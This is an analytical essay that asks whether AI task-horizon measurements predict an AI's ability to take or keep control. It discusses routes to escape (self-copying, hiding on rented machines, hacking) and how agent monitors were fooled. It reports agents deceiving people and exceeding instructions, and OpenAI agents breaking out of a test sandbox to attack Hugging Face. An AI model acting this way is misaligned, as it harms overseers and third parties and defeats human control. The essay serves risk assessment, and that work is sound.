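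METR has also tested an open-ended goal with a measurable result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. Most of that time went to ideas that failed.

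METR then gave six AI models the code from a March 2026 record and up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that survived checking. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, as much as people would achieve in 16 to 24 hours. The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, though many were not very original.

METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which buys 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage.

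Across the two experiments, agents made some progress when they had to find their own method but could time every attempt, and did badly when they also had to judge whether the result was any good. This suggests that part of the difficulty may lie in judging results, but the evidence is weak because the experiments used different models and there was only one of each kind.

### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

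Company data come from a much larger body of real work. OpenAI's success rates for its coding agents on its own researchers' tasks cover both March and October 2026, so they can show how the agents' horizons changed.

The four rates in the table below, for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight, are enough for a rough estimate. On the S-shaped curve from the first section, the odds of success at task length t are

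p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Place each group of tasks at the geometric middle of its range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length multiplied them by 0.63, which gives b ≈ 0.66. In March they were 0.30 and 0.15, which gives b ≈ 1. Solving for h produces the lower half of this table.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
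|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. At METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of 3.8, so progress on real tasks was slower but still quick. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which is consistent with the slow growth Naam describes at that success rate in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. However, the 16-minute estimate lies well outside the range of the data, and a curve with two unknowns fits two points perfectly even if its shape is wrong.

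Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, people may give them harder work, which understates progress, or learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, which exaggerates progress. OpenAI warns that the changing mix of tasks may explain some of the gain.

The rates differ greatly by kind of work, though some kinds may overlap. The figures below are OpenAI's, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

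| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The 29% for building environments resembles METR's result on evaluation design. But agents' results across the table don't divide neatly between checkable and open-ended work. Agents do well at communication, which has no answer key, and worst on code that serves a model to users, which either works or doesn't. Other factors must matter too, such as how much of a large existing system the agent has to understand. The gap between benchmarks and real work therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much worse agents are at open-ended goals.

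### Naam's reading of the gap

Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI is easier to check than his 41-fold gap at Google. Google released its data with its Gemini Argon model and covered only one period.

The benchmark side of his comparison is fairly consistent with METR's findings. Thirty-three times his 16 minutes for OpenAI is 8.8 hours. METR's original paper found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 44 hours, close to the working week that METR's update reportedly found.

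He also raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Impossible tasks should not count against a model. But coping with ambiguity and broken tools is a large part of what separates open-ended work from a benchmark, and an agent trying to escape control would face both. The unadjusted figure is therefore the better guide to how such an agent would fare.

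The most serious reply to Naam is that METR times people who are new to the code. Suppose a data pipeline breaks at an AI company. The researcher who built it could fix it in twenty minutes, while a METR contractor would need three hours. If the company estimates task length by how long its own staff would take, its figure for the same job would be one-ninth of METR's. An agent that starts without knowing the code is in the contractor's position, so part of the gap would remain even if agents performed equally well on both sets of tasks.

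Naam allows for a tenfold difference, which is too small to close his gaps at 80% success. The gap is smaller at 50%, where 40 hours on METR's scale compares with 2.2 hours on OpenAI's, a factor of 18. A tenfold discount would reduce that to less than a factor of two, and a threefold discount would reduce it to six. Nobody has measured the right discount for OpenAI's tasks, so the size of the remaining gap at 50% is unknown.

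However, a difference between clocks cannot easily explain a growing gap unless that difference also grows. On the rough fits above, the gap between OpenAI's horizon and METR's trend tripled at 80% success and grew by about half at 50% success between March and October. Faisal reports that Naam also finds a tripling, though measured since June.

### Which kind a bid for control resembles

A system could not run a check to confirm that nobody can switch it off, even though that goal sounds like a fixed end state. It could not be sure that engineers had no backup way to cut the power, or that no government was preparing to seize the machines. It would have to choose each step without a list of failing tests, and judge from incomplete evidence whether the step had helped. All five of METR's differences apply as well. Nothing scores the attempt, other agents and people are involved, money and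 computing power are limited, one mistake might expose the system, and the world changes in the meantime.

A bid for control is therefore an open-ended goal, and success on METR's tasks is weak evidence that a system could carry one out. But many parts of a bid are well specified. A stolen password either works or doesn't, and so does a copy of the system on a new machine. A system with poor judgment might still get through such parts if somebody else had worked out the plan. It might also replace judgment with trial and error where attempts take little effort and nobody notices the failures. Weak performance on open-ended goals is therefore reassuring mainly about systems that would have to act without outside direction.

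In October, the median OpenAI researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, while people supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

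These are a few people's recollections, and helping someone improve an idea is much easier than choosing a direction alone. But the change would not show up in a task horizon, because every task in METR's suite has a set goal before the agent starts.

Ability at open-ended goals should therefore be measured separately, but evaluators are not yet good at measuring it. METR can score a new model's horizon in a week or two, but METR's evaluation-design test relies on a few specialists' opinions of a few designs. If a developer's safeguards depended on whether the grade was "borderline above the bar" or "borderline below", the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

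## Breadth of competence across domains

Breadth is the range of domains in which a model performs at or above a given level. It depends on the level chosen, because a model could be broad at ten-minute tasks but narrow at tasks that take a full day. A bid for control would involve fields where METR has no tasks, such as finance, persuasion and supply chain management, and a model that excels at software may be very poor at these.

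### One system, many horizons

METR expects a model's task horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the longest could be a thousand times the shortest.

The best evidence for this comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR's researchers ran no new experiments but took public scores from nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the questions, and fitted the usual S-shaped curve of success against task length. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, they could not estimate the curve's slope, so they assumed 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks. They warn that any single result is noisy.

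In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on contest mathematics, science questions and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. METR's software figure was therefore typical of intellectual work on a screen. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. Much of the trouble was mechanical, with 75% of failures on one of these benchmarks traced to inaccurate mouse clicks.

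Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others, so the fiftyfold gap amounts to a roughly constant delay. It equals 5.6 doublings, which at four months each take nearly two years, the lag that METR reports. Tesla's self-driving software doubled its horizon only about every 20 months, so its gap widens. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

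Some domains have no meaningful horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because questions about longer videos are barely harder.

METR (2026) also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. The figure appears to come from a single experiment, *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, in which a person in London sent Claude photographs and carried out its instructions. A commenter counted three mistakes that would have ended the attempt without human help and guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes, which gives one failure per 2.3 minutes of that time. If failures occur at random at that rate, the chance of avoiding one for t minutes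 is e^(−t/2.3), which falls to one half at 1.6 minutes. The commenter's 95% interval was 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

Other readers later tried newer models in their own kitchens. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 did well, while Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both from Anthropic, failed badly. The kitchens differed and each model had one try, so the two-minute figure is weak evidence about models in general today.

### The UK's cyber series

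The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons for hacking separately. Its tasks require models to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

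In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that AISI estimated at eight hours or more. Because no task was longer than 12 hours, AISI could not tell at what task length such a model would start to fail. Without the token limit, it could not calculate a horizon.

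AI time horizons for hacking seem to have started well below those for other software work and then partly caught up. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate of six minutes at 50% success, when METR's figure for the best models was around two hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later estimate by the research firm Lyptus of about three hours for Opus 4.6, compared with METR's software estimate of about 12 hours for the same model. The gap shrank from twentyfold to fourfold, but differences in method may explain part of the change, since Peters's tests gave models a single shot and Lyptus limited them to two million tokens.

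### Two invented systems

A hypothetical system A has a 50% horizon of one month (167 working hours) in software and five minutes in everything else. System B has a horizon of one day (8 hours) in each of software, persuasion, finance, logistics and cyber operations. METR's chart would place A more than four doublings ahead of B.

The invented success curve from the first section, with exponent 0.6, shows how much the comparison depends on what a bid for control requires. The table treats every attempt as independent.

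| What has to succeed | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| One month-long software project | 50% | 14% |
| A day-long project in each of the five domains | 1 in 85,000 | 1 in 32 |
| The same five projects, with 20 tries at each | 26% | almost 100% |

If one very hard piece of software is enough, A is more dangerous. If all five projects have to succeed on the first try, B is over 2,000 times as dangerous. The ability to retry without consequences would narrow that gap, since a model with a 6% chance of success at a task would probably succeed at least once in 20 independent tries. But A would probably fail in the same way each time, and persuasion allows few such retries, because people remember a clumsy attempt to manipulate them.

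### Does control need many skills?

The case for breadth is that a system can be stopped in many ways. An AI that writes superb software can still lose if a bank freezes its account, a landlord cuts the power to its servers or an employee it tried to recruit goes to the police. Opponents will look for its weakest skills. In its study, METR makes a similar point about the economy, where the pace of automation probably depends on the last skills that AI acquires.

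The range of skills an AI system needs depends on how much it tries to control. A system that hides copies of itself on rented machines might escape human control with only security skills and a way to pay for the machines. Governing a country would take far more. The takeovers that Barak and Edelman describe therefore require broader skills than a rogue deployment that merely persists.

The argument also assumes that a system has to supply every skill itself, but it could pay a lawyer or use another company's model to write persuasive messages. Every current system would need some outside help, because somebody has to replace failed hardware. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling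 as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

This dependence is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because technicians repair servers without checking what runs on them. A hidden system could benefit from their work without persuading anyone to help. The system would become vulnerable once people knew which machines to switch off.

### Could one skill be enough?

The case for A is that one narrow skill can substitute for others. Software skill might do so by producing better AI. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, by the pseudonymous blogger tuesdaybornwhale, discusses this as the "coding is all you need" hypothesis, which holds that AI that codes well can automate much of AI research in every domain. The blogger thinks that generalising from METR's chart to other fields may depend on this hypothesis, and wants it tested. One reason to doubt it is that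 coding tasks often need less context and have simpler surroundings than other valuable work.

Under the hypothesis, A is dangerous only if software skill speeds up AI research, that research produces broader systems, and people lose control of those systems.

The evidence for the speed-up is fairly good. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on METR's review of Anthropic, that METR attributes most of the company's roughly twofold acceleration, with wide uncertainty, to AI doing AI research.

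It is harder to establish whether such research makes systems broader. Anthropic's models became much better at varied freelance work in 2026 (see the results below), but the company also had more computing power and human help, and nobody has separated the effects of these from the effect of the research. Systems may improve less in some fields, such as negotiation and warehouse delivery, because practice there is slow.

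Building a broader successor would not by itself cause a loss of control, because the successor's developers would still decide where it runs and what it may do. For control to be lost, A would have to tamper with the successor's training, or the developers would have to fail to control it for unrelated reasons. A could hardly train a large model outside an AI company, since that takes enormous computing power and A's task horizon for acquiring it is only minutes. Inside a company, the company supplies the computing power. The software route is therefore mainly a danger at AI developers, especially those that let agents change training code without close review.

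Hacking could substitute for some other skills. A system that can break into others' networks might steal money and passwords without understanding finance. But keeping access is harder than getting it, because the owner of a compromised network can disconnect it, reset the passwords and rebuild the machines. Stolen money is also useful only to someone who can spend it unnoticed. Hacking alone therefore seems more likely to be enough for grave damage than for lasting control, except possibly in attacks on systems that are too important to switch off.

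A is also odder than any real model, because hacking and software overlap so heavily. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with no live defenders by studying protocols and operating systems and building their own tools. A real system with a month-long software horizon would probably have a long cyber horizon too, which makes the narrow case stronger than A's five minutes suggests.

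### Measuring breadth with paid work

A rough way to measure breadth is to give a model many kinds of real work and count how much of it a customer would accept. The Remote Labor Index, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, does this with freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 domains, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Freelancers earned more than $140,000 in total for these projects. Scale AI reports a median of about 11.5 hours of work and $200 in pay per project.

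Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The table shows later scores. The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores come from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

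| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

These scores were far lower than one would expect from METR's horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is slightly longer than the median freelance project. If that horizon carried over to freelance work, the model would have completed about half the projects, but it completed only 4.2%.

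Within the index, the time a project takes a person is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the professionals and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the work got longer. Models could take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet they failed at short jobs such as transcribing music. The center therefore declined to calculate a time horizon. METR's curve may still work within each field, but this result undermines any single horizon for a mix of fields.

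Models still often fail at programming work, according to Welingelichte Kringen, even though METR finds long horizons on software tasks. They also often fail at projects with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. They do best at audio, images, reports and gathering data. Freelance software work includes guessing what the client will like, which automatic tests don't measure.

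After METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers only software. He guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, perhaps under 10%. Fable 5's 15.8% in July made that guess look reasonable, but six months after his essay the best score was 41.3%. His objection to the chart still holds, though breadth grew much faster than he seems to have expected.

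Some of the increase comes from better testing. For the July results, the center gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out. Budgets were $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Better testing is a weaker explanation for the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, because the score more than doubled in one minor version within the same ranking. Anyone relying on the index for warning would have had very little time between those two releases.

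Scoring is slow because people have to do it. The center tried an AI judge calibrated on earlier AI models to match human verdicts, but it rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score from human graders, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the human score. GPT-5.5 had passed off an image generator's picture as a rendering of its own 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and current agents are worst at operating such programs.

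OpenAI's GDPval also covers economically valuable digital work beyond coding. Its automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, and expect progress on all three benchmarks to track practical usefulness. But the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so a model could score highly on them and still be unable to do a whole job.

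Epoch AI tested models on work closer to whole jobs by giving them its employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested newer models. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general capability index.

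These measures cover only part of what made system B dangerous. The Remote Labor Index leaves out client conversations and projects lasting months, and none of its listed domains involves persuading people to act against their interests or moving goods through a supply chain. A model could double its score by getting better at logo design. To assess loss-of-control risk, evaluators would need a breadth index that covers the skills required to take and keep control and reports each domain's score.

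### Whether breadth and length rise together

METR's horizon would be a fair guide to breadth if one training process improved everything at once. The high correlations that Epoch AI found between benchmarks suggest that abilities do improve together, as do the similar doubling times that AISI estimates for hacking (4.7 months) and other software work (4.2 months). AISI also found general-purpose models improving in fields far from software. They score well above PhD-level experts on AISI's biology questions and are catching up in chemistry, though answering questions is much easier than running a laboratory.

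Developers train a large model on text from every field, which raises many abilities together. They then add reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task, which raises the abilities those tasks require more than it raises others. This second kind of training lets developers partly choose which abilities are strongest, so a company that wanted a model with excellent programming ability and poor social skills could move some way towards one.

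Differences between models support this. GPT-5.5 did well at the coffee test, which Fable 5 failed, yet Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects. The coffee result is only an anecdote, but no single score could represent both orderings. Even Fable 5.2 is uneven. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, judges it "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps remaining. When asked to start a business earning at least $20,000 a year, Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced the first issues of a service for equipment sales representatives. This does not show that customers will pay for the service.

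Unevenness also makes a system's weakest skill a poor basis for reassurance. If a model is bad at using computers because it misplaces clicks, fixing that fault could improve its computer use sharply by letting it apply planning skill it already has. Lags that come from slow or expensive practice, as in robotics, should close more gradually. Anthropic estimates that robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously could not. At that rate, halving the remainder would take 34 years. Evaluators who find a short horizon in some domain therefore need to know why it is short before they take reassurance from it.

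## Performance against people who resist

Nobody in the tests described so far was trying to make the model fail. A bid for control would meet active opposition, meaning people who know or come to suspect what a system is doing, try to stop it, and adapt to its moves. A guard who hears someone trying a door handle, calls a colleague and changes the lock is active opposition, but a locked door alone is not, because it is no harder to open on the tenth attempt than on the first.

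METR can measure how long people take to fix a software bug because every engineer faces the same bug. There is no comparable measure for talking a bank into unfreezing an account, because the time it takes depends on who answers the phone and what they have already heard.

### An hour of chess

Chess shows the problem in numbers. A player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, depends on the two players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength:

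E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Ro − Rp)/400))

Here Rp is the player's rating and Ro is the opponent's. Against someone 400 points weaker, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Against someone 800 points stronger, the exponent is 2, so the expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01. If both games lasted an hour, they would have the same length on METR's scale, but their average expected score of 0.46 is far from the expected score in either game.

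Chess is also a well-specified task, since checkmate is a fixed end state that anyone who knows the rules can recognise. Opponents therefore make a time-based measure unreliable even when the goal is clear.

METR's S-shaped curve has the same form as the Elo formula, with task length in place of the opponent's rating. On the invented curve with exponent 0.6, doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success on every task by about 1.5, the same as gaining 72 rating points in chess. A bug doesn't get harder to fix as models improve, but a chess opponent can train too, and if both players gain 72 points, the odds between them don't change.

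Chess differs from real opposition because a chess player tries to win from the first move, whereas a company's staff may not know they have an opponent. Suppose the staff have a 2% chance of noticing a hidden system each day. Its chance of going unnoticed for n days is 0.98^n, which falls to one half after about 34 days. Once the staff suspect something and start searching, the daily risk might rise to 20%, and the system would have an even chance of lasting about three days. Neither calculation depends on the length of task the system can finish.

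### METR's study of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines how AI agents working inside AI companies would fare against those companies. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it going. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI.

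METR's June 2026 progress report gives the results of six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges used to judge the agents' capabilities. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth, and working out what an opponent knows and will do next.

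METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The same agents, in the same weeks, had long horizons on checkable work, so someone who knew only their horizons would have overestimated how long they could keep a rogue deployment running against people trying to find and stop it.

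METR's comparison does not completely isolate the effect of opposition, because an agent that is hiding also has trouble checking whether it has succeeded. An agent rebuilding a program can run it and see what fails, but a hiding agent may not learn that an engineer has noticed it until the engineer acts. The agents may have been weak at stealth because they had opponents, because they got no feedback, or both. The cause hardly matters for today's risk, but it matters for forecasts, because developers could fix a lack of feedback by letting agents practise against monitors.

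In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. If that software had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught them almost immediately. The most capable models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to do what the researcher did. The monitoring would be much weaker against a model that could plan without writing anything down, even if that model had the same task horizon.

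METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 such incidents in METR's findings. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

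METR acknowledges that the companies' cooperation had limits. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. The assessment's age is a more serious limitation. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report had appeared by early December. At METR's recent doubling times, horizons would have grown four- to sixfold since March, but nobody has published a comparable update on stealth.

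### The UK's simulated networks

AISI tests models' hacking skills by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

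*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as "a single long-horizon cyber range task". The range does measure length, but nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. The institute already knew of this gap, as Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had criticised traditional hacking exercises for representing defensive monitoring poorly.

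AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, only partly closes the gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. AISI took five months to build it, and a model solved it on first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

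Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but neither people nor AI responded to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI calls its findings a floor on what the models can do. That is reasonable for breaking into a network with no active defenders, but there is no floor yet for evading a team that fights back, because the range had no such team. For the next version, Mathur lists tighter isolation and two different starting points but doesn't mention defenders.

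A test by the security company Irregular comes closer to measuring stealth. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular gave the model 22 small challenges in three fields, one of which is evasion, and it solved 20 of them at least once. But one success is a generous standard for stealth, since a real intruder that fails the first time may not get a second try.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) explains why few tests include defenders. The team, at the policy research institute RAND, had earlier given people a set of hacking challenges with 2025 chatbots to help them, and almost no one solved the harder ones. In 2026 the team gave the same challenges to AI agents, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers concluded that tests now need live defenders, who make a test more expensive and complex, and whose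 skill affects the result.

Chess rates all players in one pool, so a win over a strong player counts for more. Evaluators could do something similar by running several models against several defence teams and estimating a rating for each. They would need many contests, and the defenders would learn between them, so ratings might not hold for more than a few months. A model that recognised it was being tested might also hold back. Still, a rating against named defence teams would come much closer to measuring performance under opposition than task-horizon length does.

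### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment, but they got out. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an advanced internal prototype. OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

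METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The next day OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely attackers and moved to contain them. OpenAI therefore took about eight days to notice suspicious activity after hundreds of its agents began attacking another company, but it then began to contain them within about a day.

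That sequence fits METR's conclusions from the spring. The agents could act at scale while unobserved but did not stay hidden once people started looking. The sequence is only weak evidence about how well agents could resist containment, because an agent trying to do well on a test has little reason to prepare for a shutdown. Agents trying to avoid containment might have behaved quite differently after the first day.

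The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the episode a "significant loss of control" and said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. It was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could still step in. It does show that an opponent's apparent strength can differ greatly from its strength in practice. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents do so much, so fast, that people often cannot supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Reading the 70,000 messages and files at one per minute, eight hours a day, would take 146 days.

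Senator Josh Hawley makes a harsher accusation. He says OpenAI already knew its agents were misbehaving and let them keep working for weeks before the attack, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. If he is right, the weak point was OpenAI's willingness to act on what it had noticed, which no test of an agent's stealth would have revealed.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was among the models that broke into Hugging Face. The prototype may have done the hardest work, and hundreds of agents can try more approaches than one. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on AISI's range did not mean it was harmless to real companies.

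### Shops with difficult customers

A model's opponents can be customers as well as security staff. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. Customers talked the model into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving some goods away. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

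Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, had already built a simulated version, *Vending-Bench*, to test whether a model can run a simple business coherently over a long period. A formula determines what the simulated customers buy, so they cannot plead for a discount. Over months of simulated trading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more money on average than the one person who tried it, although some of the model's runs went badly wrong. A newer model running the real shop gave away its stock to office workers who asked for it. This comparison only suggests that pressure from people explains the difference, because the simulation also left out many other difficulties of a real shop.

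Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools, stricter procedures and a second agent as manager. The shop's finances improved, and it gave far fewer discounts. But when Anthropic put a similar machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give its goods away. The reporters were active opponents, with more time and more interest in breaking it than ordinary customers have. Andon Labs's second version of Vending-Bench also adds suppliers who overcharge or cheat.

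These failures partly reflect what the models were trained to do. Anthropic attributes much of Claude's generosity in running the shop to training that makes it eager to help, and a system trying to keep power might bargain harder. People trying to stop a gullible rogue system could also talk it into revealing where it was running.

### Whether this skill only lags behind length

A defender of METR's chart can reply that skill against opponents is only delayed, as skill at operating a computer by sight has been. If skill against opponents also trails by a fixed L months, and horizons double every d months, the chart overstates that skill by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a delay of eight months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is four. Developers could correct for this, and even if they didn't, the error would be on the safe side because they would be warned eight months early.

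Some evidence fits this picture. METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months, and the Hugging Face attack came four months after METR's assessment period ended. Attacking skill is also rising quickly. Irregular found that average success on CyScenarioBench, one of its hacking suites, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which nearly quadruples the odds of success. But these tests measure attacks, and L remains a guess because nobody has used the same method at two dates to measure how well models evade an alert human team.

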